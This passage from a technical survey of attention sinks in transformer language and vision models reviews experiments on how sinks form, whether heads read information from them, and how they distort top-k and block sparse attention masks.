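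Ran-Milo and colleagues conclude that different architectures form sinks through different mechanisms, since models without learned position vectors or query biases also have sinks. Their conclusion fits both sets of interventions better than a single account of the role of position encoding does.

### What training experiments add

Gu and colleagues trained small Llama-style models, with about 60 million non-embedding parameters, and changed one condition at a time. They trained the standard model on 5 billion tokens over 20,000 steps. Sinks appeared between steps 1,000 and 2,000 and became more common as training continued, reaching 18% of heads.

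A lower learning rate, which makes each weight update smaller, delayed the sinks and produced fewer of them, even when training ran for more steps to compensate. Batch size made no difference. Sinks disappeared when the model trained on too little distinct data for the same number of steps, and a further check indicated that overfitting was not the cause.

Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, had a less regular effect. Sinks occurred in 15% of heads without weight decay, 41% at a strength of 0.5 and 6% at 2.0, where the model had become clearly worse. More sinks do not necessarily mean a better model, since the model at 0.5 predicted text slightly worse than the standard model, with a loss of 3.80 against 3.73.

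Changes to the training data and objective could move the sink. When Gu and colleagues replaced the first token of every training text with a random one, 27% of heads had a sink there. When they randomized the first two tokens, only 2% had a sink at the first position and 14% had one at the second. Putting a fixed token at the second or third position in every text also moved the sink to that token. When they trained the model to predict only what followed a given prefix of several tokens, the sink appeared somewhere within the prefix. The first token was also isolated in the random-token and fixed-token experiments, so isolation makes it a convenient sink but not the only possible one.

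Gu and colleagues then gave each head an extra learned key whose value was fixed at zero. The sink moved to this key in 73% of heads and disappeared from the first token, with no loss of performance. Adding a learned value without a key had almost no effect. As they increased the norm of the extra key's fixed value, the sink moved back to the first token. The model evidently has to put attention somewhere and tends to put it on a key that adds little to the output, though what a head gains from this is a separate question.

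Softmax creates that need by making the attention weights sum to 1. Gu and colleagues replaced it with a sigmoid, which sets each weight between 0 and 1 independently of the others. Only 0.4% of heads then had a sink, but the share rose to 30% when the researchers rescaled the sigmoid weights to sum to 1. The two models had similar validation losses (3.70 and 3.74). This comparison is the clearest evidence that the fixed sum helps cause sinks, because both models use a sigmoid.

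The result also held for models with 1 billion parameters, where sinks fell from 45% of heads with softmax to 2.5% with independent sigmoids. The sigmoid model had no massive activations and a slightly higher loss, 3.10 against 3.07. Because rows in the unnormalised models did not sum to 1 during training, the researchers rescaled the computed weights before measuring sinks, which makes the percentages comparable.

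### Sinks without massive activations

In 2024, Sun, Chen and colleagues suggested that massive activations help produce sinks. Sun, Canziani and colleagues tested whether the connection is necessary by changing the design or training of their 7-billion-parameter model.

| Change to the model | Perplexity | Heads with a sink (%) | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0 | 3,818 |
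| Extra normalisation after each block | 9.8 | 44.7 | 520 |
| Extra normalisation after each block, with input normalisation only for queries and keys | 10.0 | 42.0 | 92 |
| Each entry squashed separately in place of normalisation | 10.0 | 61.0 | 153 |
| Attention layers in place of feed-forward layers | 10.8 | 73.9 | 637 |
| No weight decay | 10.4 | 33.8 | 12,275 |
| Training loss only on positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0 | 38,470 |

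The second, third and fourth rows show that sinks remain common when the largest activation falls by a factor of 7 to 41. The third row is the clearest case of sinks without massive activations, because its largest activation is 92 and the minimum to count as massive is 100. The values in the other two rows, 520 and 153, could still count. The fifth row shows that a feed-forward layer isn't necessary either, since attention layers can build up large values more gradually.

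In the last row, conversely, activations become ten times larger while most sinks disappear, so a massive activation does not guarantee that queries will align with its key. The loss in that model ignored the early positions, so Sun, Canziani and colleagues interpret the result as evidence that models learn sinks mainly for predictions from short contexts.

These experiments show what a model can learn when its design changes before training, so they do not show that the sinks in a finished Llama model would survive the removal of its massive activations. The GPT-2 interventions address that kind of question more directly. Zeroing the key-matrix columns for the massive entries removed about a third of the attention to the first position, so a trained model can depend on its massive activations even though another model can form sinks without them.

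The order in which the massive activation and the sink appear also varies between models. In *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*, the massive activation at a relocated BOS comes before the sink in Llama-2-7B but after it in Mistral-7B.

### Changes in the hidden states before a sink forms

In *Before Attention Sinks Form*, Yang and Song (2026) looked for other signs that a sink is about to appear. They defined the start of a sink as the first layer in which at least half the heads gave the first position more than 30% of their attention, averaged over later queries. In some models, this layer varies from prompt to prompt. Qwen3 formed a sink at layer 3 for 10 prompts and at layer 7 for 40, but the abrupt jump in its largest activation came at layer 6 in both groups. The jump therefore cannot explain the sinks that had already formed at layer 3.

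Yang and Song therefore examined the hidden states of all tokens as a matrix with one row per token. The singular values of this matrix measure how much the token vectors vary along each of a set of independent directions. They compared prompts in the same model at the same layer, so that a predictor could not succeed merely by using differences between layers.

Adding summaries of the singular values to measures of current attention improved predictions of whether a sink would form in the next layer. Average precision, which is 1 when every positive case ranks above every negative one, rose from 0.857 to 0.913. In a stricter comparison within each model and layer, the improvement was 0.107 for sinks that formed within two layers and 0.053 within three, and it disappeared at four. On 372 additional Qwen3 prompts, the estimated improvement was still positive, but its confidence interval included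 zero. These results are correlations, and their strength depends on the prompts.

Yang and Song also changed the largest singular values after a layer had computed its attention, keeping the directions and the total variation the same, and compared the effect with that of random changes of equal size. Later sink strength fell by 0.008 in Qwen2.5 and 0.015 in GLM-Z1, and rose by 0.056 in GPT-OSS. The shape of the hidden states therefore influences later sinks, but the effects are small and their sign depends on the model. They traced the immediate effect in Qwen2.5, where the change made the next layer's queries match the first token's key less well.

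## Does a head that attends to a sink read information from it?

Gu and colleagues gave small models an extra key with a value of zero, so that attending to it transfers nothing. Most of the sinks moved to that key, and performance did not suffer. In an ordinary model, a sink is a real token with its own value vector, so a head that attends to it adds at least a little to the residual stream.

In the invented row of 8,192 keys, the sink has a weight of 0.90 and a value norm of 0.1, so its contribution has a length of 0.09. The four needle tokens contribute 0.015 each, or 0.06 together if their values point in the same direction. The sink gets 15 times as much attention as the needle but contributes only 1.5 times as much. Its contribution is still the largest of any single token in the row.

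For the purpose of tracing a fact through a long text, a head reads from a token if a different text would have produced a different vector there. A vector that is the same in every text can't carry a fact from the text, but it can still affect what later layers compute. Much of the dispute about sinks comes from confusing whether a sink's vector carries information from the text with whether it affects later layers.

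### What a first-token sink can contain

In a model that generates text from left to right, the first token attends only to itself, so its vector at every layer depends on that token alone. If the token is a BOS, a given head computes the same value vector for it in every text, so that vector contains no information about what the text says.

Without a BOS, the first word takes this position, and a head that attends to it could read some information about which word it is. Little of that information remains in the Llama and Qwen models, because massive activations and normalisation make the inputs to later attention layers nearly identical whichever word comes first. A full stop or newline can gather information from earlier text, but normalisation suppresses most of that too if the token develops a massive activation.

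The weight on the sink can vary from query to query. A head might put 95% of its attention on the BOS token for one query and 20% for another, which adds a longer or shorter copy of the same vector. This difference in weight carries information about the query and the keys it matched, not about the BOS token, but an attention map still shows the weight as a link to the first token.

This argument does not apply to BERT or to vision transformers, which process images as a sequence of small patches. Their attention runs in both directions, so any token can collect information from the whole input.

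### Heads that do nothing

Clark and colleagues suggested in 2019 that BERT's heads attend to separators when their usual function does not apply. In *Quantizable Transformers* (2023), Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort examined the values as well as the attention weights and developed this idea into the no-op hypothesis. They wanted to store activations at lower precision, which is difficult when a few are far larger than the rest.

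In a BERT model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, over 97% of the extreme activations in two late layers occurred at separators, full stops and commas. The dimension with the most extreme activations belonged to a head that often put nearly all its attention on these tokens. The value vectors of these tokens were small, so the head added almost nothing to the token representations. For other inputs, the head moved some of its attention to ordinary tokens and partially updated the representations.

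Bondarenko and colleagues argue that the extreme activations arise because softmax never produces an exact zero. A head that should leave a token unchanged must raise the sink's score far above all others, and training keeps increasing the gap. They tested this with a clipped softmax, which in one setting turns every weight below about 0.03 into exactly zero. The largest activation in BERT fell from 735 to 20, and perplexity improved slightly, from 4.49 to 4.41. The experiment supports their account of the extreme activations but does not measure what information an individual head reads from its sink.

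Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024), in *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, studied when a head becomes inactive. They first trained a one-layer transformer on sequences of characters. After most characters, the next one was drawn from a fixed table of probabilities, but after three triggers ("t", "e" and a space), it repeated the character before the trigger. The trained head attended to the preceding character at triggers and to the BOS token elsewhere. Removing the attention layer ruined the copying but left the other predictions unaffected.

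They found a similar switch in Llama-2-7B. Head 25 in layer 16, counting from zero, attends mostly to the sink on Wikipedia text but not on computer code from GitHub. When they set the head's output to zero, the prediction loss rose markedly on code and barely changed on Wikipedia. This is direct evidence for the no-op view in a language model, because they measured the effect on predictions.

The test covers one head, which Guo and colleagues chose because its behaviour is easy to describe, although they report similar context-dependent behaviour in many others. It also removes the head's entire output, so it cannot separate the sink's contribution from the small contributions of other tokens. *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues, 2025) likewise treats inactivity as dependent on the input. A head with a high sink mass on one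 kind of text may therefore be important on another.

Guo and colleagues also followed the training of OLMo-7B through its published intermediate versions. In layer 24, the first token and the full stops came to receive over 90% of the attention, while their value vectors became much shorter than those of other tokens. They propose that a feedback loop causes this. A short value vector makes attention to a token harmless, so training shifts more attention there. The added attention makes any remaining value more disruptive, so training shrinks it further. The measurements fit this account, but they come from a single prompt of two short sentences.

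### How small a sink's value has to be

Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, give a bound on the value vector of a no-op sink. Suppose that every query in a group puts at least $1-\epsilon$ of its attention on the sink $s$, that the head's output for each of these queries has a length of at most $\delta$, and that no value is longer than $V_{\max}$. Then

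$$\lVert v_s \rVert \le \frac{\delta + \epsilon V_{\max}}{1-\epsilon}$$

The proof splits the output into the sink's contribution and that of the other tokens. The other tokens share at most $\epsilon$ of the attention, so their contribution has length at most $\epsilon V_{\max}$. Since the output has length at most $\delta$, the sink's contribution has length at most $\delta + \epsilon V_{\max}$. Dividing by the sink's attention weight, which is at least $1-\epsilon$, gives the bound.

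With $V_{\max} = 1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, a sink that receives at least 99% of the attention can have a value norm of at most 0.06. At 90%, the limit is 0.17. At 50%, it is 1.10, which rules out nothing because no value has a norm above 1. Even when the output is exactly zero, the bound is informative only if the sink receives more than half of the attention. Below that, the other tokens can cancel a sink value of ordinary norm.

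The bound also assumes that the output is small, so it cannot show that a given sink is a no-op. Showing that requires measuring the values or the output. The values must be measured after the output matrix is applied, since that matrix can lengthen some vectors and shorten others.

### The measured size of sink values

In *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention*, Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues (2026) measured value vectors in five Llama, Gemma and Mistral models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. For each head, they divided the norm of the first token's value vector by the median norm in that head. Each model's median ratio was between 0.05 and 0.30. They describe the sink values as 3 to 10 times smaller than typical ones, but a ratio of 0.05 means 20 times smaller.

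Sink values are thus much shorter than ordinary values in all five models, but a large attention weight can make up for this. If a typical value has a norm of 1, a sink with a weight of 0.90 contributes 0.045 when its value norm is 0.05, and 0.27 when its value norm is 0.30. A single content token with a typical value norm would need 27% of the attention to match the larger contribution.

For each query, Mudarisov and colleagues then found the token with the largest product of attention weight and value norm, and they classified each head by which token most often had the largest product. The table gives the percentages of heads classified under the sink and under no privileged position. The ranges cover two collections of text.

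| Most frequent winner | Model | Heads (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Sink | Llama-3.2-1B | 60.0–60.7 |
| Sink | Gemma-7B | 50.7–51.1 |
| Neither the sink nor the current token | Llama-2-7B | 68.8–73.5 |
| Neither the sink nor the current token | Mistral-7B | 52.9–53.1 |
| Neither the sink nor the current token | Gemma-2B | 50.0–52.8 |

In two of the five models, the sink still ranks first most often in over half the heads after weighting by value norm. These figures use values before the output matrix is applied, so the ranking could change once that matrix converts them into the vectors the head adds to the residual stream.

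The classes are only a rough guide to which heads can be removed from a model. Mudarisov and colleagues removed heads in an order based partly on the classes and compared this with several simpler rules, including random removal. In Mistral-7B, some of the simpler rules did as well or better at intermediate levels of removal. One first-layer head in Gemma-7B mattered so much that they kept it in every comparison. A large sink contribution therefore does not prove that a head is useful, and the sink's share of attention is not a safe basis for removing heads.

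### A small vector with a steady direction

The direction of the sink value also matters. Mudarisov and colleagues compared it with the directions of other values by cosine, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and −1 for opposite ones. The median cosine between two non-sink values was about 0.1 in the Llama and Mistral models and 0.4 in the Gemma models. The median between the sink value and a non-sink value was about −0.1 to −0.2 in all five models.

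The sink therefore points slightly against the content. Mudarisov and colleagues interpret this as a learned subtraction rather than a pure no-op. Under Guo and colleagues' theory, however, a good no-op may need such a subtraction.

In a simplified version of their character task, the scores for the next character after a non-trigger are

$$\log p + \frac{e^{\alpha}}{e^{\alpha}+M}\,\beta + \frac{1}{e^{\alpha}+M}\sum_k M_k\,\xi_k\, e_k$$

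Here $p$ holds the correct probabilities, which the feed-forward part already supplies. The sink has an attention score $\alpha$ and a value $\beta$. Of the $M$ other characters, $M_k$ are of type $k$, each with an attention score of 0 and a value of length $\xi_k$ along its own axis $e_k$. The last term is the content these characters still add because softmax always gives them some weight.

The prediction is best when entry $k$ of the sink value is

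$$\beta_k = c - e^{-\alpha} M_k\,\xi_k$$

for any constant $c$. Substituting this into the first formula cancels the leaked content and leaves the same constant added to every score, which does not affect the probabilities. A sink value of zero would leave the leak in place.

The same calculation applies to a head that puts 90% of its attention on the sink. If the attention-weighted average of the other tokens' values is $m$, those tokens contribute $0.1m$ to the head's output. The sink cancels this contribution if its value is $-m/9$, a vector one-ninth as long as $m$ that points in the opposite direction.

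The measured cosines fit this explanation but don't confirm it, because they don't show whether the subtraction helps the model. The theory also assumes that every text contains the same number of each character. In real text, the leaked content varies, so a fixed sink value can cancel only its average.

The subtraction matters more when the head is reading information from the text. Suppose that in the invented row the sink value has a cosine of −0.15 with a direction shared by all four needle values. The sink's contribution of 0.09 then removes 0.0135 from the needle's 0.06, or almost a quarter. The sink therefore changes how strongly the needle's fact reaches the residual stream, although it supplies no fact about the text.

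### Rescaling and over-mixing

A sink also affects the output by taking attention away from other tokens. If $\bar{v}_i$ is the average of the other values, weighted by the attention they receive, the output is

$$o_i = A_{is} v_s + (1-A_{is})\,\bar{v}_i$$

The sink's weight determines how much of the average reaches the head's output. Guo and colleagues found that in layer 24 of OLMo, different queries gave the sink nearly the same score. With a fixed sink score, the weight on the other tokens depends on how well their keys match the query.

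If the sink has a score of 8 and 1,000 other keys each have a score of 0, the other keys together receive 25% of the attention. Adding one more key with a score of 10 raises the non-sink share to 89%, nearly all of it on the new key. The sink therefore reduces attention to weak matches but still allows a strong match to receive most of the attention.

*A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) calls this role rescaling. Rescaling is compatible with the no-op view, which covers the case where the head's output is scaled close to zero. The partial updates that Bondarenko and colleagues saw in BERT lie between a full update and a no-op. Gu and colleagues' sigmoid models had almost no sinks, which also fits this account, because a head in those models could lower every weight without sending attention elsewhere.

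*Why Do LLMs Attend to the First Token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) offers a reason why a model would benefit from heads that add little when they attend to a sink. Each attention layer mixes information between positions, and after many layers too much mixing can make the vectors at different positions hard to tell apart. Attending to a sink limits this mixing because it leaves less attention for the other tokens.

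The argument does not require the sink value to be zero. Fesser and colleagues prove that adding the same vector to every token leaves the differences between tokens unchanged. A constant sink value can therefore protect these differences as well as a zero value can, provided that the tokens attend to the sink equally.

If over-mixing is the main reason for sinks, they should become stronger as models get deeper and train on longer texts. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that the share of heads with a sink fell sharply when the training loss ignored the early positions, which is hard to reconcile with over-mixing as the main reason. Over-mixing may still contribute, but it does not explain that drop.

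### Sinks that send the same vector to many tokens

A sink whose value vector has an ordinary norm can act as a broadcast, delivering the same substantial vector to many tokens. Fesser and colleagues distinguish broadcasts from no-ops partly by this norm, which is small in a no-op. The second signature of a broadcast is that the head's output has a rank of about one, meaning that its vectors for different tokens are nearly all multiples of a single vector.

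They measure this with the stable rank of the matrix that holds one output vector per token:

$$\mathrm{sr}(O) = \frac{\lVert O \rVert_F^2}{\lVert O \rVert_2^2}$$

The numerator is the sum of the squared singular values, and the denominator is the square of the largest. The ratio is 1 when all the outputs lie along one direction and higher when they spread over several.

The two broadcast signatures are not independent. If nearly all the attention goes to one token with an ordinary value, that value dominates every output, so the rank is close to one. It is therefore mainly the value norm that distinguishes broadcasts from no-ops. Neither signature shows whether the shared vector depends on the input.

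To test the signatures, Fesser and colleagues trained small models on two artificial tasks, each with sequences of 32 random vectors. In the no-op task, a single head had to leave some tokens unchanged and erase others. It could use the same special token at the start of every example. The head put 99.3% of its attention on this token when processing tokens that had to stay unchanged, and 1.2% when processing tokens to be erased. After multiplication by the output matrix, the special token's value had a norm of 0.063, compared with 7.872 for ordinary tokens.

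In the broadcast task, a two-layer model had to select one token, which differed between examples, and add a transformed copy of it to every position. The selected token received over 90% of the attention in both layers.

The table shows how the error on each task changed when Fesser and colleagues altered the sink. The broadcast figures are for changes in the second layer.

| Change to the sink | Error in no-op task | Error in broadcast task |
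|---|---|---|
| None | 0.019 | 0.048 |
| Set its value to zero | 0.019 | 3.073 |
| Use the sink value from another example | 0.019 | 1.949 |
| Use an ordinary token's value from another example | 0.500 | 2.013 |
| Remove attention to it and rescale the rest | 0.144 | 2.269 |

Zeroing the sink's value has no effect on the no-op task but severely harms the broadcast task, so it separates the two cases. Removing attention to the sink harms both tasks, because tokens that used the no-op sink now have to take in ordinary values.

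Swapping the sink's value vector between examples tests whether it depends on the input. In the no-op task, the swap changes nothing because the special token is identical in every example. In the broadcast task, the swap sends the other example's content to every position. The error relative to the output that this content should produce fell from 1.914 to 0.230. Inserting an ordinary value instead changed the output by about as much as the swap did, but raised this error to 2.123.

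The first layer gave a different result, even though the selected token received a similar share of the attention there (93%) as in the second layer (97%). Zeroing the token's value in the first layer raised the task error to 4.365, so the model depended on it. But swapping values between examples transferred almost none of the other example's content. Two layers with nearly the same attention pattern can therefore play different roles, and a large effect from zeroing does not prove that a sink carries that content.

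A shared vector can also be useful without containing any content. *Attention Sinks: A "Catch, Tag, Release" Mechanism for Embeddings* (Zhang, Khan and Papyan, 2025) proposes that a sink attracts a group of tokens, adds a shared vector to them as a tag, and releases them into the residual stream, where later layers can use the tag to find the group. Even if the tag is the same in every text, there is information in which tokens receive it, because that depends on their queries. A vector with a small norm could serve as a tag if later layers are sensitive to its direction.

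### The same tests in trained models

Fesser and colleagues looked for the two signatures in trained vision transformers, not trained language models. In DINOv2-G, a large image model, they found both types of sink. Sinks in early and middle layers mostly had value norms below 0.2 times the ordinary level. Those in deeper layers had ordinary value norms and outputs with a rank of about one. A version with registers, extra tokens that can absorb attention, also had both types, though most of its sinks resembled no-ops.

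They then changed the sinks and measured the effect on the final representation of the image. For no-op-like sinks, zeroing the value or replacing it with the sink value from another image had little effect. Replacing it with an ordinary value or removing attention to the sink was much more disruptive. For broadcast-like sinks, zeroing the value also had a large effect.

Swapping the values of broadcast-like sinks between images had much less effect than inserting an ordinary value. These sinks therefore deliver largely the same vector from image to image, at least in the heads tested. That vector has an effect, but it carries little information about the particular image.

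How often each type occurs depends on the counting rule. Fesser and colleagues trained a separate group of image models and counted a token as a sink when at least 90% of the queries gave it half or more of their attention. They called a sink no-op-like if its value norm was at most 0.2 times the average of the other tokens, and broadcast-like if it was at least 0.5 times that average. Their standard model had 0.25 no-op-like and 0.09 broadcast-like sinks per image. When they required every query to meet the attention threshold, both counts fell to 0.02.

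Either count is small compared with the 368 heads in the layers they examined. Around 90% of heads in Llama models have a sink by Gu and colleagues' measure. The criteria differ, but sinks are clearly much rarer in this image model, so language models may not have the same mix of no-ops and broadcasts.

The measurements by Mudarisov and colleagues give a better indication for language models. Their median ratios range from 0.05 to 0.30, all below the broadcast threshold of 0.5, and the lower ones fall within the no-op range. Individual heads may still differ from the median, and measuring a ratio doesn't show what would change if one intervened on the head.

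The best-known intervention in language models, the sliding-window experiment of Xiao and colleagues, can't settle whether a head reads information from a sink. Dropping the first tokens from the cache removes attention to them and rescales the remaining attention weights, which harmed both the no-op and the broadcast task. The sharp rise in perplexity shows that Llama-2-13B depends on having tokens to absorb attention, but not that it reads information from them. The newline control suggests that the model needs little or nothing specific to the original words.

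In image generation, even the effect of removing a sink depends on the outcome measured. Wu and Summa blocked attention to the strongest sink of every head in a middle layer of Stable Diffusion 3 and generated images for 553 prompts. The score for how well the images matched their prompts changed by −0.0005 (95% confidence interval −0.0017 to 0.0007), within the margin of 0.002 that they had set for a negligible change. But removing sinks changed the images' appearance about six times as much as blocking the same number of random tokens.

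### Delimiters as summaries

Full stops and newlines need separate treatment because, unlike a BOS, they can attend to the text before them. Chen, Shi and colleagues (2024) based their SepLLM method on the idea that a separator can hold a condensed version of the preceding segment. The method keeps only the first tokens, the separators and the most recent tokens in the cache. They report comparable performance with a much smaller cache.

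If this works because separators store summaries, attention to a full stop may be how a fact from the preceding sentence reaches the answer, and discarding the link as sink attention would hide that. But training with such a cache strongly encourages a model to store information in its separators, so the model's success does not show how much an ordinary model stores there.

Heads can read summaries from some delimiters and use others as no-ops. In Llama-2-7B, only the first full stop or newline develops a massive activation, which leaves little information about the text at that position for later heads to read. Later full stops keep ordinary hidden states, which can hold a summary. The full stops that Guo and colleagues examined in layer 24 of OLMo received heavy attention but had small value vectors, so attending to them resembled a no-op in that layer, though heads in other layers may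 have read information from them.

The swap that Fesser and colleagues used could distinguish the two cases in a language model. A researcher would keep the attention weights fixed and replace the value of a full stop with that of a full stop after a different sentence. This should move the model's predictions towards the other sentence if the full stop holds a summary that the head reads, and change almost nothing if the full stop is a no-op.

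## What does a sink do to a top-k mask?

A top-k mask ranks keys by score, so it keeps a strong sink regardless of what the head gets from it. The sink appears in the mask as the same 1 whether it is a no-op, a broadcast, or a full stop that holds a summary. It also takes a place that another key could have had, and affects how much the other kept weights rise when the softmax is recomputed over the kept keys.

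### The sink takes a place in nearly every row

The invented row has one sink, four needle tokens and 8,187 background keys. The table shows what a top-k mask keeps from it.

| k | Sink | Needle tokens | Background keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 64 | 1 | 4 | 59 |

At k = 4 the mask has room for the whole needle, but the sink takes the first place and one needle token is dropped. At k = 64 the mask keeps the whole needle, but 59 of the 64 kept keys are background. Together these 59 keys have 0.03% of the attention, yet the mask doesn't distinguish them from the needle tokens. Which background keys are kept is arbitrary here because they all tie. In a real row, small differences in score would decide.

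A sink takes up one of the k places in the mask, which matters less as k grows. That place is a quarter of the total at k = 4, 1.6% at k = 64 and 0.05% at k = 2,048. The effect is larger when a researcher reads the whole map as a network of routes. If every query in an 8,192-token text keeps the sink at k = 64, the sink has 8,192 incoming links, while the average token has about 64.

Tracing paths through several layers makes this worse, because the first token can attend only to itself, so a path that reaches it stays there. Suppose a researcher traces back from the last token through ten layers, with one head of this kind in each, and follows each kept link equally often. About 94% of the paths end at the first token when k = 4, and about 15% when k = 64.

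A sink takes one place in a top-k mask however long the text is, so in a long text the needle competes mainly with other tokens. In *Retrieval Capacity of Self-Attention Under Competition*, Mudarisov, Burtsev and State (2026) kept one supporting fact fixed and added up to 4,000 tokens of unrelated text around it. The fact's tokens fell in the attention ranking and received less attention. In several of the four models tested, each head then had to keep substantially more tokens to preserve the answer. The increase was weaker and less regular in the Qwen model.

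### A block keeps the sink's neighbours too

A mask over blocks keeps or drops all the tokens in a block together. With blocks of 32, the first block of the invented text contains the sink and 31 ordinary tokens. Those 31 tokens together receive only 0.015% of the attention, but the sink brings the block's total to 90%, so the block ranks first and the mask keeps all of them. With blocks of 128, the mask keeps 127 other tokens along with the sink.

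A top-k mask would keep a link from the answer to the first block even if the head attended only to the sink in that block. The link is easy to misread as evidence that the model used its instructions, because a long prompt often starts with a title or instructions.

Selecting blocks makes it easier to keep the whole needle. If its four tokens lie in one block, that block has 6% of the attention and ranks second, so k = 2 is enough to keep it. Any further places go to background blocks with about 0.016% each.

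### Without the sink, the other weights rise sharply

Renormalisation divides each kept weight by the coverage of its row. In the table below, the needle's contribution is the length of the vector it adds to the head's output, assuming the needle's four value vectors all have length 1 and point in the same direction.

| Keys kept | Coverage | Weight of each kept needle token | Needle's contribution |
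|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.00 | 0.015 | 0.06 |
| Sink and 4 needle tokens | 0.96 | 0.016 | 0.06 |
| Sink and 3 needle tokens | 0.945 | 0.016 | 0.05 |
| All except the sink | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| 4 needle tokens | 0.06 | 0.25 | 1.00 |

The mask in the last row contains exactly the tokens that hold the fact, but it raises each needle weight from 0.015 to 0.25, about 17-fold, so the head adds far more of the needle to the residual stream than it does in the full model. The k = 4 mask, which keeps the sink in place of one needle token, changes the needle's contribution by only about a fifth.

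Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *SpargeAttention2*, a sparse attention method for video generation, split the error of a masked row into two parts. If $C_i$ is the coverage and $\tilde{o}_i$ the output after masking and renormalisation, then

$$o_i - \tilde{o}_i = \sum_j (1-M_{ij})A_{ij}v_j \;-\; \Big(\frac{1}{C_i}-1\Big)\sum_j M_{ij}A_{ij}v_j$$

The first sum is the contribution of the dropped keys. The second is the amount by which renormalisation inflates the contributions of the kept keys. When the mask keeps only the needle, the sink's missing contribution has length 0.09, because its value vector is short, and the background adds at most 0.04. The inflation of the needle's contribution has length 0.94. Nearly all the error therefore comes from removing the sink from the softmax denominator.

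A general bound relates the error to coverage. *A Mathematical Theory of Top-k Sparse Attention via Total Variation Distance* is the title of a 2025 paper that measures the distance between the full and the renormalised weights as half the sum of their absolute differences. This distance equals the discarded share of the attention, $1-C_i$. If no value vector is longer than $V_{\max}$, then

$$\lVert o_i - \tilde{o}_i \rVert \le 2\,V_{\max}\,(1-C_i)$$

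With $V_{\max}=1$, the bound is 0.08 for the mask that keeps the sink and the needle, and 1.88 for the mask that keeps only the needle. The bound uses only the weights, so it is lower when the mask keeps the sink, even if the sink's value is zero.

### Tests of the denominator's role

Masking a key's score before the softmax removes it from the denominator, so the other weights rise, while setting its weight to zero after the softmax leaves the other weights unchanged. In the invented row, zeroing the sink's weight after the softmax removes only the sink's own contribution of 0.09.

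*Re-ttention* (2025) compares the two denominators on a video generation model, with the same sliding-window mask and 66% of the links removed. A visual comparison of the generated videos supports keeping the full denominator, but it concerns every key outside the window, so it does not isolate the sink's effect. The sliding-window failure that Xiao and colleagues found in language models is more direct evidence, since adding back four initial tokens was enough to repair it.

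Renormalisation can also help. In *Retrieval Capacity of Self-Attention Under Competition*, many more top-ranked tokens were often needed when they kept their original weights than when the weights were renormalised. This fits the arithmetic above. If all the values in a row were identical, a mask that only deleted links would shrink the output to $C_i$ times its proper length, and renormalising would restore it exactly. When the mask keeps the sink, coverage tends to be high and the correction small. Renormalising is dangerous when the mask has dropped a key with most of the weight.

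A larger error in one layer does not always produce a larger error in the final output. *Beyond the Sink Interpretation* compares removing the BOS token in its robot-control model by masking its score and by zeroing its value. Masking changed the attention layer's output more on average, but changed the robot's final action less from all 15 starting states. Measurements within the layer show that the redistributed attention did not come close to replacing the missing BOS contribution. In that model, the vector BOS contributes evidently matters, as well as its place in the softmax denominator.

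These results affect any method that judges a mask by whether it preserves the model's output. If the model depends on its sink, the mask has to keep the sink even if no head reads anything from it, so preserving the output does not show that each kept link carries content. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* makes a related distinction between heads and tokens. Some heads that attend mainly to the BOS token may be expendable, but removing the token itself can substantially degrade a model trained to rely on it.

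### The kept set mixes two kinds of token

The sink also changes the geometry of the kept set, as Mudarisov and colleagues found in their study of value vectors. They took the N keys with the most attention and asked whether the contributions of these keys form a group distinct from the rest. They measured the distance $D_j$ from each key's contribution to the sum of the selected contributions and combined two fractions:

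$$P_N = \frac{N}{N + \#\{j \text{ unselected}: D_j \le \max_{\text{selected}} D\}}, \qquad R_N = \frac{\#\{j \text{ selected}: D_j < \min_{\text{unselected}} D\}}{N}$$

$$F_N = \frac{2P_N R_N}{P_N + R_N}$$

$P_N$ falls when unselected contributions lie as close to the sum as the farthest selected one. $R_N$ is the share of selected contributions that lie closer to the sum than every unselected one. The separability score $F_N$ is 1 when all selected contributions meet this condition and 0 when none do.

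Mudarisov and colleagues computed the separability score for the last query of 1,024-token texts, in every head of five Llama, Gemma and Mistral models. Sets chosen by attention were more separable than random sets of the same size. The top-N set very often included the sink, even at small N, and its score was much lower when it did. For Llama-3.2-1B at N = 16, the score was about 0.6 without the sink and 0.15 with it. The paper describes the general drop as roughly twofold, but in this example it is about fourfold. The gap was widest for N between 8 and 32.

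The invented row shows how one token can have this effect. Suppose the four needle values are at right angles to one another, and the sink value has a cosine of −0.15 with each, consistent with the slightly negative cosines measured in these models. For the needle alone, $F_4$ is 1. Adding the sink shifts the sum so far towards the sink's contribution that all four needle tokens are farther from the sum than the background keys, whose contributions are almost zero. $F_5$ is then about 0.001, although the head's attention and values have not changed.

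A low score therefore doesn't mean that the head failed to read the needle. Mudarisov and colleagues warn against treating the score as a measure of meaning, cause or relevance to a task. A high score also proves little, since at N = 1 the score is 1 even for a randomly chosen token, unless another contribution is identical. In *Retrieval Capacity of Self-Attention Under Competition*, the set sizes with higher separability often caused a greater loss in prediction, because small sets separate well but leave out too much.

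Heads with the sink among their top 16 keys may differ in other ways from heads without it, so the fall from 0.6 to 0.15 may not be due entirely to the sink. Removing a selected sink from the sum tests its effect more directly. This can change the sum's direction substantially when N is small, but has less effect as N grows.

Mudarisov and colleagues conclude that top-N attention is not a uniform signal of relevance, and they put the usual working range of sparse attention at N between 8 and 32. That range is plausible for masks that people inspect by eye, but some recent selectors keep 2,048 tokens or more per query, and a single sink has much less influence on a sum over that many tokens.

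### Some selectors reserve a place for the first block

Designers of sparse attention have long known to keep the start of the text. Nawrot and colleagues describe early methods that keep a fixed set of initial tokens and a window of recent ones, and block methods that always keep the first block. Other methods estimate attention and choose the keys or blocks that should capture the most of it. If the estimates are accurate, these methods will choose a strong sink without a special rule.

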